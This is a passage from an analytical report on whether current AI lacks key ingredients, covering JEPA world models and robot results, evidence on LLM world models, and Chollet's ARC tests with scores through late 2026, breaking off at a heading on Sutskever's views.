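Meta published V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. Its encoder, with up to a billion weights, trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the vectors of hidden parts of each clip. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements.

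They tested the result on arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data. The comparison was with Octo, a model that learns to copy recorded robot movements and that they had trained further on the same collection of robot data. Each figure is an average over 20 attempts:

| System | Grasp a cup | Grasp a box | Pick up and place a cup | Pick up and place a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 65% | 25% | 80% | 65% |
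| Octo | 15% | 0% | 15% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 was clearly better, but these rates are rough. Placing a box succeeded more often than grasping one, even though a robot has to grasp a box before it can place it. For the pick-and-place tasks, the experimenters also gave the system two intermediate pictures, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination, which removed much of the long-range planning. They had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

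Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, after training it further on robot data. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, so picking up and placing one object would take more than an hour, and it never succeeded at that task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action while evaluating ten times as many plans. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting pixels is wasteful for planning, at least with the generators of 2025.

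### RoboJEPA

The strongest JEPA result of 2026 is probably in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), published in October and also from Meta. The team trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The data included 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2's predictor had used. They used a newer version of V-JEPA 2's encoder and kept it frozen.

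On a real robot arm, the planner got only one picture, showing the final state. Zholus and colleagues also tested two vision-language-action models, which are language models extended to take in images and output robot movements. These models got their instructions as text.

| System | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |
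| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA was much better than the language-based models at grasping and lifting, but much worse at picking up and placing, the hardest of the three tasks. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because its robot training data rarely contains the word "lift", and they warn against a direct comparison because the systems had different goals and training. A system that fails at 73% of pick-and-place attempts isn't close to being able to clear a dinner table. I think the results are disappointing for anyone who expected either approach to be far ahead.

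The paper is more useful as evidence on how suddenly this ingredient might arrive. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error on new scenes follows a formula in the amount of computation C used for training:

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is an error floor that more computation can't get below, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula, fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights, closely predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. With the constants fitted for the real robot, going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations removes a little under half of the error above the floor, and going to 10²² removes nearly 60% of what remains above it.

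Abilities appeared at different points along this smooth curve. In simulation, models learned to move the arm to a target at about 10²⁰ operations and to do so while holding an object at about 3 × 10²⁰. Success at getting around an obstacle rose sharply at about 10²¹. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² operations could push an object towards a target, but all those trained with more had some success. The pushing results alone would have looked like a jump, but someone tracking the error would have expected it.

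More computation wasn't enough by itself. Zholus and colleagues first trained the models to predict only two steps ahead, and small models often beat large ones on the obstacle task. When the researchers trained them to predict ten steps ahead at the end of training, with sharper images, performance rose steadily with model size.

The largest run used 9.5 × 10²² operations, about a ten-thousandth of the 10²⁷ that Greenblatt expected for LLMs. A company could in principle use 10,000 times as much compute on a world model tomorrow, but the fitted floor suggests that more compute alone would help little, because RoboJEPA is already close to the best it can do with its current data and training method. Developers would also need more robot data, which takes much longer to collect than text. LeCun doesn't expect a sudden takeoff.

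### Other results of 2026

In January, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) called the performance of JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". Two papers from October report large gains over earlier designs. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) trained the world model together with a component that proposes sensible actions, so that the planner doesn't have to sample blindly. Success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

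*Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects rather than as a grid of image patches. It succeeded at 86.1% of its robot-arm tasks, against 35.2% for the updated V-JEPA 2. A better predictor with the old grid reached 58.3%, so the predictor and the switch to objects each accounted for roughly half of the improvement. These gains came from several different changes within ten months, which looks like granular progress, although each paper chose its own tasks and the gains can't be added together across papers.

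### A world model that keeps learning while it plans

All these models stay fixed after training, which is also Sutton's and Patel's complaint about LLMs. If an object is heavier than anything in the training data, the planner will make the same wrong prediction after every move. In June 2026, *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, introduced a method for correcting this. New York University's data science centre presented the method that November in its newsletter, *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026).

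The system plans, carries out the first few movements, and compares the result with its prediction. It then makes one small training adjustment to the last layers of the encoder and predictor, using the five most recent movements, and plans again. This adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round. No one has to label the data, because the next image shows whether the prediction was right.

Letting the model keep adjusting helped most where it had seen little data. On a simulated task of pushing a shape into position, a model trained on 1,000 recorded attempts with one shape succeeded with that shape 28.1% of the time when the model stayed fixed and 60.8% when it kept adjusting. A fixed model trained on 16 times as much data reached 43.5%. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the best adjusting version raised success from 53.3% to 78.7%. In the maze the model had trained on, adjusting made almost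 no difference, because the fixed model already succeeded about 83% of the time.

AdaJEPA is a small step towards continual learning. Each attempt starts from the same original model, so the system loses what it learned in the last one, as Titans' memory is lost when its context ends. Wang and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and found that it helps less when a new situation requires something the original training never covered.

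### Generative world models

Other companies use the term "world model" for systems that do generate pixels. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a description, such as a snowy mountain at dusk, into a virtual place that a user can walk around in for a few minutes. World Labs, founded by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, makes Marble, which produces three-dimensional scenes from text. The company released its newest model, *Atlas*, on 1 September 2026. Atlas works with text, images, video and 3D, and can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video while keeping the scene consistent as the camera moves. World Labs expects it to keep improving with more computation.

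蒋 distinguishes these from a true world model, which would sit inside an agent and let it predict the results of its decisions. On that view, Marble is a 3D generator and Genie 3 is a game simulator, though agents could practise in it. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 comes closer. It learned a model of the computer game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model until it could find diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions. 蒋 also reports a disagreement between Danijar Hafner, who led Dreamer 4, and Randall Balestriero, who has worked on JEPAs with LeCun. Hafner doubts that the representation should be as compressed as in a JEPA, and points out that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but predicts in an abstract space. Balestriero accepts that nobody yet knows how to tell whether the abstractions a JEPA keeps are the useful ones.

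Hafner's position weakens LeCun's argument more than Genie does. If a system can learn by reconstructing pixels and still plan in a compact space, it avoids much of the computation that made Cosmos so slow. It also has no problem with collapse.

JEPAs also have difficulty with uncertainty. Suppose a ball rolling towards a post is equally likely to bounce left, recorded in the vector as −1, or right, recorded as +1. A predictor that gives a single answer and minimises the squared distance will predict 0, which would mean the ball went straight through the post. Ignoring unpredictable detail is sensible for grass, but some unpredictable events matter. Generative models deal with this by sampling one possible future at a time. LeCun's 2022 design allowed for several futures, but RoboJEPA gives only one answer. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions a JEPA that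 predicts probabilities, but researchers have so far studied it only in theory and toy experiments.

### Do LLMs already have world models?

The most common reply to LeCun is that an LLM has to learn a world model to predict text well. A network finishing a sentence about a glass falling off a table does better if it represents what happens to falling glasses.

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to flip a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is hard to explain unless the network had a model of the board and used it.

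The best-known evidence on the other side is a 2024 study in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. It became very good at giving valid routes, but when they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. The map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. In a 2025 study, Vafa's group trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them well, but when they trained it further to output the forces between the bodies, the forces it gave didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

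All of these networks were small and trained on one kind of data, so neither side can safely extend the results to a leading LLM. The results do show that a network can predict accurately with or without a correct model of the world, so good answers alone aren't enough to establish that it has one. The useful test is to change the conditions, as Vafa's group did with the streets, and check whether the predictions stay accurate.

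V-JEPA 2 can be compared more directly with language models. In one test, models had to use video from a cook's kitchen to predict what the cook would do one second later. V-JEPA 2 included the right action in its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which used a language model with 8 billion weights. Even the smallest V-JEPA 2, with 300 million weights, scored 32.7%. This supports LeCun on physical prediction, though the language model dated from 2024 and LLMs have improved a great deal since.

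In software, the evidence goes against LeCun. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) gives his definition of a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". An LLM agent that edits a large program has to anticipate what the edit will break, and by 2026 the best agents did this well enough to complete jobs that take a professional a day. So LLMs seem to have a world model of code, and it would be more accurate to say that they have a poor model of physical space than that they have no world model.

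### An elastic term

Li calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI, and LeCun says it is becoming a buzzword. In an article translated and adapted by 蒋, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says the term has come to stand for everything that current AI systems lack. She says nobody has settled what a world model should model, or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce general intelligence. She worries that the industry will use the term as a label for every gap between today's AI and AGI.

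Her complaint matters for predicting a jump. If "world model" means a network that predicts the next state of a scene, several groups already have one, and it hasn't caused a jump. If it means whatever would let a machine reason as flexibly as a person, its arrival would be a large jump by definition, but the term no longer describes anything a laboratory could build.

Mitchell also thinks other things are missing, including a system's knowledge of what it does and doesn't know. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, says that people have many world models and switch between them, and doubts that making one model larger would reproduce this. Hafner says that today's models need to predict over longer stretches of time, because people don't imagine a journey one millisecond at a time. LeCun regards the world model as a key part of an intelligent system, but not the whole.

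### AMI Labs

Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that AMI Labs had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. According to heise's *World model instead of LLM*, the company had about a dozen employees at the time and offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. AMI's partners include Nabla, a healthcare company whose former chief executive co-founded AMI.

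The money hasn't led to a product yet. Michael Rabbat, who runs AMI's work on world models and was an author of V-JEPA 2, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Wikiwand's *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says that nobody expects a saleable product for about five years. As of December 2026, AMI doesn't appear to have released a model of its own, and its public output is mainly research papers such as AdaJEPA.

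LeCun is unlikely to have a long lead if JEPAs turn out to matter. Meta, the company he left, built the largest one and has released its weights and training code, so a rival could start from that model within a week.

### Attach it or replace the LLM?

Developers can already attach a JEPA to a language model. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to an LLM, and the combined model scored 84.0% on a test of answering questions about videos, the best result at the time for a model with about 8 billion weights. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) added a latent world model to a vision-language-action model. On one real task, picking up a banana, it and π0.5 both succeeded about half the time. But when a grasp failed, VLA-JEPA, unlike π0.5, opened the gripper and tried again, a behavior it had learned from videos of people.

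These combinations improve an LLM's visual input or a robot's learned behaviour, but they don't change how the LLM works. LeCun wants a system that chooses its actions by searching for the ones whose predicted result is closest to a goal. He argues that this would also make it controllable. In an interview that VentureBeat quotes, he said that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". That claim is too strong, because the planner minimises a distance between learned vectors. If the encoder has left out something that matters, such as the vase beside the cup, the planner will ignore it too. RoboJEPA's failures at pick-and-place show that a plan with a low predicted distance can still fall far short of the goal.

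To replace LLMs in LeCun's sense, a JEPA would have to handle language, mathematics and code as well as an LLM does, and nobody has shown one that does. The published JEPAs work on images, video and robot movements. An LLM that calls a world model as a tool when it needs to move something looks much easier to build, and it could arrive in stages as world models improve. That would give AI better physical skills without replacing LLMs, although LeCun would probably not consider it real intelligence.

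## François Chollet, program synthesis and the ARC tests

François Chollet thinks LLMs lack the ability to work out a new method for a problem unlike any they have seen. He is a French software engineer who worked at Google until late 2024 and created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. There is no agreed test for a "world model", but Chollet has published three tests of the ability he says LLMs lack since 2019, and they show fairly precisely when AI systems gained it. By November 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on all three.

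### Intelligence as efficiency

In his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills on unknown tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation he and Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, shortens this to how quickly you can learn new skills. On this definition, having a skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by training a system on enough data. A person who plays Go passably after an afternoon has learned far more from each game than a program that plays brilliantly after millions of practice games.

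Chollet defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas the usual definition is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. A system trained separately for every office job could meet the usual definition but not Chollet's.

He described a pretrained LLM as a store of small programs, meaning procedures it has absorbed from text, such as sorting a list or turning a paragraph into a sonnet. A prompt retrieves one of these or blends several. Tests of early LLMs gave some support to this picture. In 2023, Tom McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better at decoding messages when every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, a shift common online, than when the shift was rarer. The procedure is the same for any shift, so a system that understood it should do about equally well on all of them.

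Chollet argued that larger models would store more programs but still couldn't invent one for a new situation. Knoop made the same case in Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, where he said LLMs were "effectively doing very high dimensional memorization". In 2024 Chollet said OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, because the whole industry had followed it into LLMs. Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

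### A puzzle

The 2019 test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30. This is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, in which 0 is black, 1 is blue, 2 is red, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

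```
     Example 1              Example 2              Test
1 1 0       0 2 2      3 3 3       0 0 2      0 0 0
1 0 0  -->  0 0 2      0 0 0  -->  0 0 2      4 0 0  -->  ?
0 0 0       0 0 0      0 0 0       0 0 2      4 4 4
```

In example 1, a blue shape becomes red and faces another way. It could have been mirrored or given a quarter turn clockwise, because both give the same result for this shape. In example 2, a mirror image would leave the green bar along the top, but the bar ends up down the right side, so the rule is a quarter turn clockwise. Green also becomes red, so the rule isn't just "change blue to red". The answer to the test is therefore a red shape with the rows 2 2 0, 2 0 0 and 2 0 0.

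The puzzles use only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, basic geometry and counting. Each puzzle is different, so memorising old ones shouldn't help. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%.

### Program synthesis and its search problem

Program synthesis means solving a problem by searching for a program that reproduces the given examples. For the puzzle above, suppose the search can use four operations: a quarter turn, a mirror image, "change blue to red" and "change every colour to red". There are 16 two-step programs. Eight of them fit example 1, and only two of those also fit example 2. Those two combine a quarter turn with "change every colour to red", one in each order, and they give the same answer.

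This method needs only two examples, and anyone can read the rule it finds. But the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. With a more realistic set of 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 10²⁰ ten-step programs. A computer testing a billion programs a second would need about 3,000 years to try all the ten-step ones.

Chollet proposed that a neural network should guide the search. People looking at a puzzle quickly think of a handful of possible rules instead of considering every one. A network trained on many puzzles could similarly pick out promising operations. If it narrowed 100 operations to five at each step, there would be about 10 million ten-step programs, which the same computer could test in a hundredth of a second. But the search fails if the network leaves out an operation the program needs. If the right operation is among the five 90% of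 the time at each step, the network includes all ten only 35% of the time.

Program search works to some extent both with and without neural networks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a search with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combining it with a neural system raised the score on a contest leaderboard to 31.53%. SOAR, which won a 2025 paper award from ARC Prize, is closer to Chollet's proposal. It uses an LLM to write candidate programs, trains the LLM further on its own searches, and reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

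### ARC-AGI-1, 2019 to 2024

The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force search over handmade operations. Chollet and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the best score was still about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up LLMs more than 10,000-fold since the first contest. Plain LLMs did much worse, rising by Chollet's count from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. These results are the best evidence for his original claim.

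In the 2024 contest the top scores rose to 53.5% and 55.5%. The main advance was test-time training, in which the network trains briefly on each puzzle's own examples before answering. In December 2024 OpenAI tested an early version of o3, the successor to o1. It scored over 75%, and 87.5% in its best configuration. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough", according to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He had made his remark about OpenAI setting the field back six months earlier.

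*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the initial cost at about $4,500 a puzzle, though a person can solve one in about 30 seconds. About a year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, a nearly 400-fold fall in cost.

Chollet interpreted o3 as searching through possible chains of reasoning, written in ordinary language, much as program synthesis searches through code. OpenAI's researchers described it more simply, as an LLM trained with more reinforcement learning.

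### ARC-AGI-2, 2025 to 2026

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but with puzzles that combine several rules. People take about five minutes on each. ARC Prize (2025) said at the launch that its tests expose gaps that don't close just through "scaling up". In May 2025 o3 scored 3%. The scores then rose like this:

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | |
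| December 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement loop | 54% | $30 |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | |

The costs for 2025 come from ARC Prize. In a refinement loop, the system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, and uses the errors to propose a better one. This is program synthesis with an LLM guiding the search, so the 54% score is some evidence for Chollet's proposal. But the system that achieved it cost nearly 14 times as much as Opus 4.5 alone, and within about six months an ordinary model had beaten that score for a tenth of the price.

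Contest entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, also caught up. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the Grand Prize with a score of 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that three other teams passed the 85% threshold.

High scores may also come from companies training their models on similar puzzles. A company can have a model write and solve new puzzles, check the solutions by computer, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat. After millions of these puzzles, few in the test would be unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, believes this happened with both grid tests, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number, though the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or its colour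 code. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much the data helped.

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the instructions give no rules and no goal beyond winning. The player has to work out by experiment what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

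The score depends on how few actions the player takes. For each completed level it is:

level score = min(1.15, human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human baseline is the number of actions a typical tester took to finish the level on a first attempt. An AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%, but the test stops a player that has used five times the human number. Thinking and tool use inside the model don't count as actions.

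Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for level 1 to 5 for level 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an AI matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and fails level 4. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%, although it finished three of the five levels. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 40%.

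ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, and often six or more did. A typical person might not finish them all.

### The scores of 2026

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. After that, scores rose quickly.

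Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and decides what the model sees from earlier turns. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the memory features that a company built for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Adapter |
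|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% to 81% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The range for Fable 5.2 comes from two reports. Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in November, and Faisal gave 81.2% in his account of ARC Prize's December results.

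Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web corrected its own coverage in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, noting that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large rise in eight weeks.

The adapter result is probably the better answer to Chollet's question. A person playing a new game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and the standard harness removes most of that memory from the model. The adapter also contains no advice about the games. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should cope with it. That is reasonable, but it makes the test partly a test of note-taking.

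With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. But the model's standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses.

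### Did scale supply the ingredient?

This record could mean that no special ingredient was missing, and that more computing power and reinforcement learning were enough. It could also mean that developers added the missing ingredient through long reasoning, written code and refinement loops, in which case Chollet was partly right.

If "scale" means bigger pretraining runs, the record supports Chollet. Four years of scaling took plain LLMs from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and according to the ARC Prize Foundation, the latest ones still did badly in March 2026 if they couldn't reason before answering.

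Experiments that change only the software around a model, not its weights, also support Chollet's view. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan, which is close to the method Chollet recommends. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Part of the rise came from replaying low-scoring games with more reasoning and keeping the better score, but that can't explain most of it. The model evidently had abilities that the standard harness didn't bring out, which makes this one of the clearest examples of a capability overhang. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two simpler changes, keeping earlier reasoning and compressing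 the history, were enough to triple GPT-5.6's score.

Chollet has objected to this kind of evidence. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, he argued that when a model succeeds only inside elaborate scaffolding, the intelligence belongs to the people who designed the scaffolding. ARC Prize's early tests support him, since a harness from researchers who had studied three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

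GPT-6 Astra is better evidence for the other reading. Its score rose to 62.7% in the standard harness, without code to run or anyone's strategy to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that its training run was the company's largest, on more than 100,000 chips. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the improvement came from size and how much from changes in method.

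Long reasoning also mattered less than one might expect. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at that setting and 62.7% at the highest. So extra reasoning seems to have mainly made up for Astra's poor memory between turns. Its weights already held most of what it needed to learn an unfamiliar game.

The way Astra played complicates this. In its notes, it reduced each game to a shorthand of objects, rules and planned moves, such as an instruction to extend one coloured arm to length 3 and then retract another. When ARC Prize let it run code in a different harness, it wrote maze solvers and planners for particular games. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols as well as neural networks, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).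 But nobody appears to have built a symbolic component into Astra. If it learned to write symbolic models during ordinary training, then Marcus and Chollet were right that a general problem-solver has to write such models, but wrong that LLMs couldn't learn to do it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning counts as a new ingredient or as more scaling. Developers could apply it to the LLMs they already had, and then improved it mostly by doing more of it. Chollet's claim holds for the LLMs he described from 2019 to 2024, but his forecast that the industry was taking the wrong approach was mistaken.

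Targeted training could still undermine both readings. If companies trained on thousands of imitation ARC games, the scores would mostly reflect how well that training covered the test. ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the private games differ from the public ones, but it can't see what companies train on. The best check is a task nobody had a reason to train for. In the same autumn, leading models began to improve with practice at Epoch AI's obscure board game, which suggests at least some of the ability is general.

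### A step or a slope

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 looks most like a sudden jump. Scores rose slowly for four years, reached about 55% in the 2024 contest, and jumped to 87.5% within weeks with o3. But at $4,500 a puzzle, o3 was too expensive to change much. Reducing the cost took another year, and ARC-AGI-2 scores rose over about 18 months through many models from several companies.

On ARC-AGI-3, the standard scores went from 1.5% to 62.7% in about three months. The squared formula exaggerates such a rise, since an AI that cuts its actions from five times the human number to the same number goes from 4% to 100%. But most of the rise probably came from models understanding more games, because ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

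The ability that ARC-AGI-3 measures also seems to be separate from skill at the grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. The leading models gained something over the summer that similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't reflect.

Scores on other tests didn't all jump comparably when GPT-6 Astra arrived. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 tests, put Astra clearly first. OpenAI's lead on ARC-AGI-3 was also brief, as Google passed 97% about six weeks later and Anthropic about ten weeks later. So scores on a test built to expose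 a missing ingredient can jump very suddenly while general capability rises at roughly its usual pace, and rivals can catch up within three months.

### Chollet's response and Ndea

In February 2026 Chollet expected AI to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, or sooner if the big labs targeted it, according to a post quoted in a Hacker News thread. AI did so a little over five months after the test's release. Pixel Magazine reports that in September he said progress was twice as fast as he had forecast, and that he moved his AGI forecast earlier. He still doesn't expect a sudden intelligence explosion.

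Chollet and Knoop don't accept that AGI has arrived. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had, Knoop replied that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The organization points out that the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of the real world.

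Chollet is also trying to build the missing ingredient himself. After leaving Google, he founded a laboratory called Ndea with Knoop, which they announced in January 2025. It aims to combine deep learning with program synthesis, as he had proposed, to make systems that learn as efficiently as people. No Ndea system appears among the scores that ARC Prize lists for June to November 2026. Chollet and Knoop run both the best-known test of what LLMs lack and a company whose approach depends on LLMs lacking it, so there is reason to treat their interpretations with some care, although they have reported the LLMs' successes promptly and generously.

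### The next test

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. The foundation is also considering how to test whether an AI can improve itself.

This departs from the principle behind the earlier tests, which was to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize has said that AGI will have arrived when no such tasks are left. Inventing something new isn't easy for most people, and by December 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do since 1859. ARC Prize answers that AI can now work through open problems once someone has stated them formally, but that coming up with the ideas is different. That may be right, but if ARC-AGI-4 contains tasks that ordinary testers also fail, a low score won't show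 that LLMs lack something people have.

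## Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis: better generalisation and the power to invent

Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis helped build the current paradigm, and neither wants to give up large neural networks. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, contributed to the GPT models and o1, and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Sutskever thinks models generalise too poorly, meaning what they learn in one situation carries over too little to others. Hassabis thinks models can't yet come up with truly original ideas, which is close to the "invention gap" that ARC Prize wants to test in 2027.

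### Strong scores and elementary errors

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said it confused him that models did so well on hard tests yet had so little effect on the economy. His example was a model that fixes a bug for a user but introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first, and the two can alternate indefinitely.

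Sutskever offered two explanations. The one he called more whimsical is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other is that people have to design the tasks for reinforcement learning, whereas pretraining uses all the available text. Designers who want good scores on release day probably take inspiration from the tests. This would do little harm if skills carried over widely, but Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

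Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second will have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every competition problem there is and then generate variations.

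A 15-year-old who has heard 20,000 words a day has heard about 110 million words, and a large LLM trains on roughly 200,000 times as much text. The teenager knows far less, but Sutskever says their knowledge is deeper and they wouldn't make the mistakes that models make.

A year later the evidence is mixed. Even the best models fell short of an employee in Epoch AI's test of real work, which is the mismatch Sutskever described. But in the autumn, leading models learned unfamiliar video games and improved with practice at an obscure board game, which a model exactly like the first student should not have been able to do. Nobody has a good measure of generalisation across everything a person might do, so it is hard to say how much of the gap has closed.

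### The teenage driver

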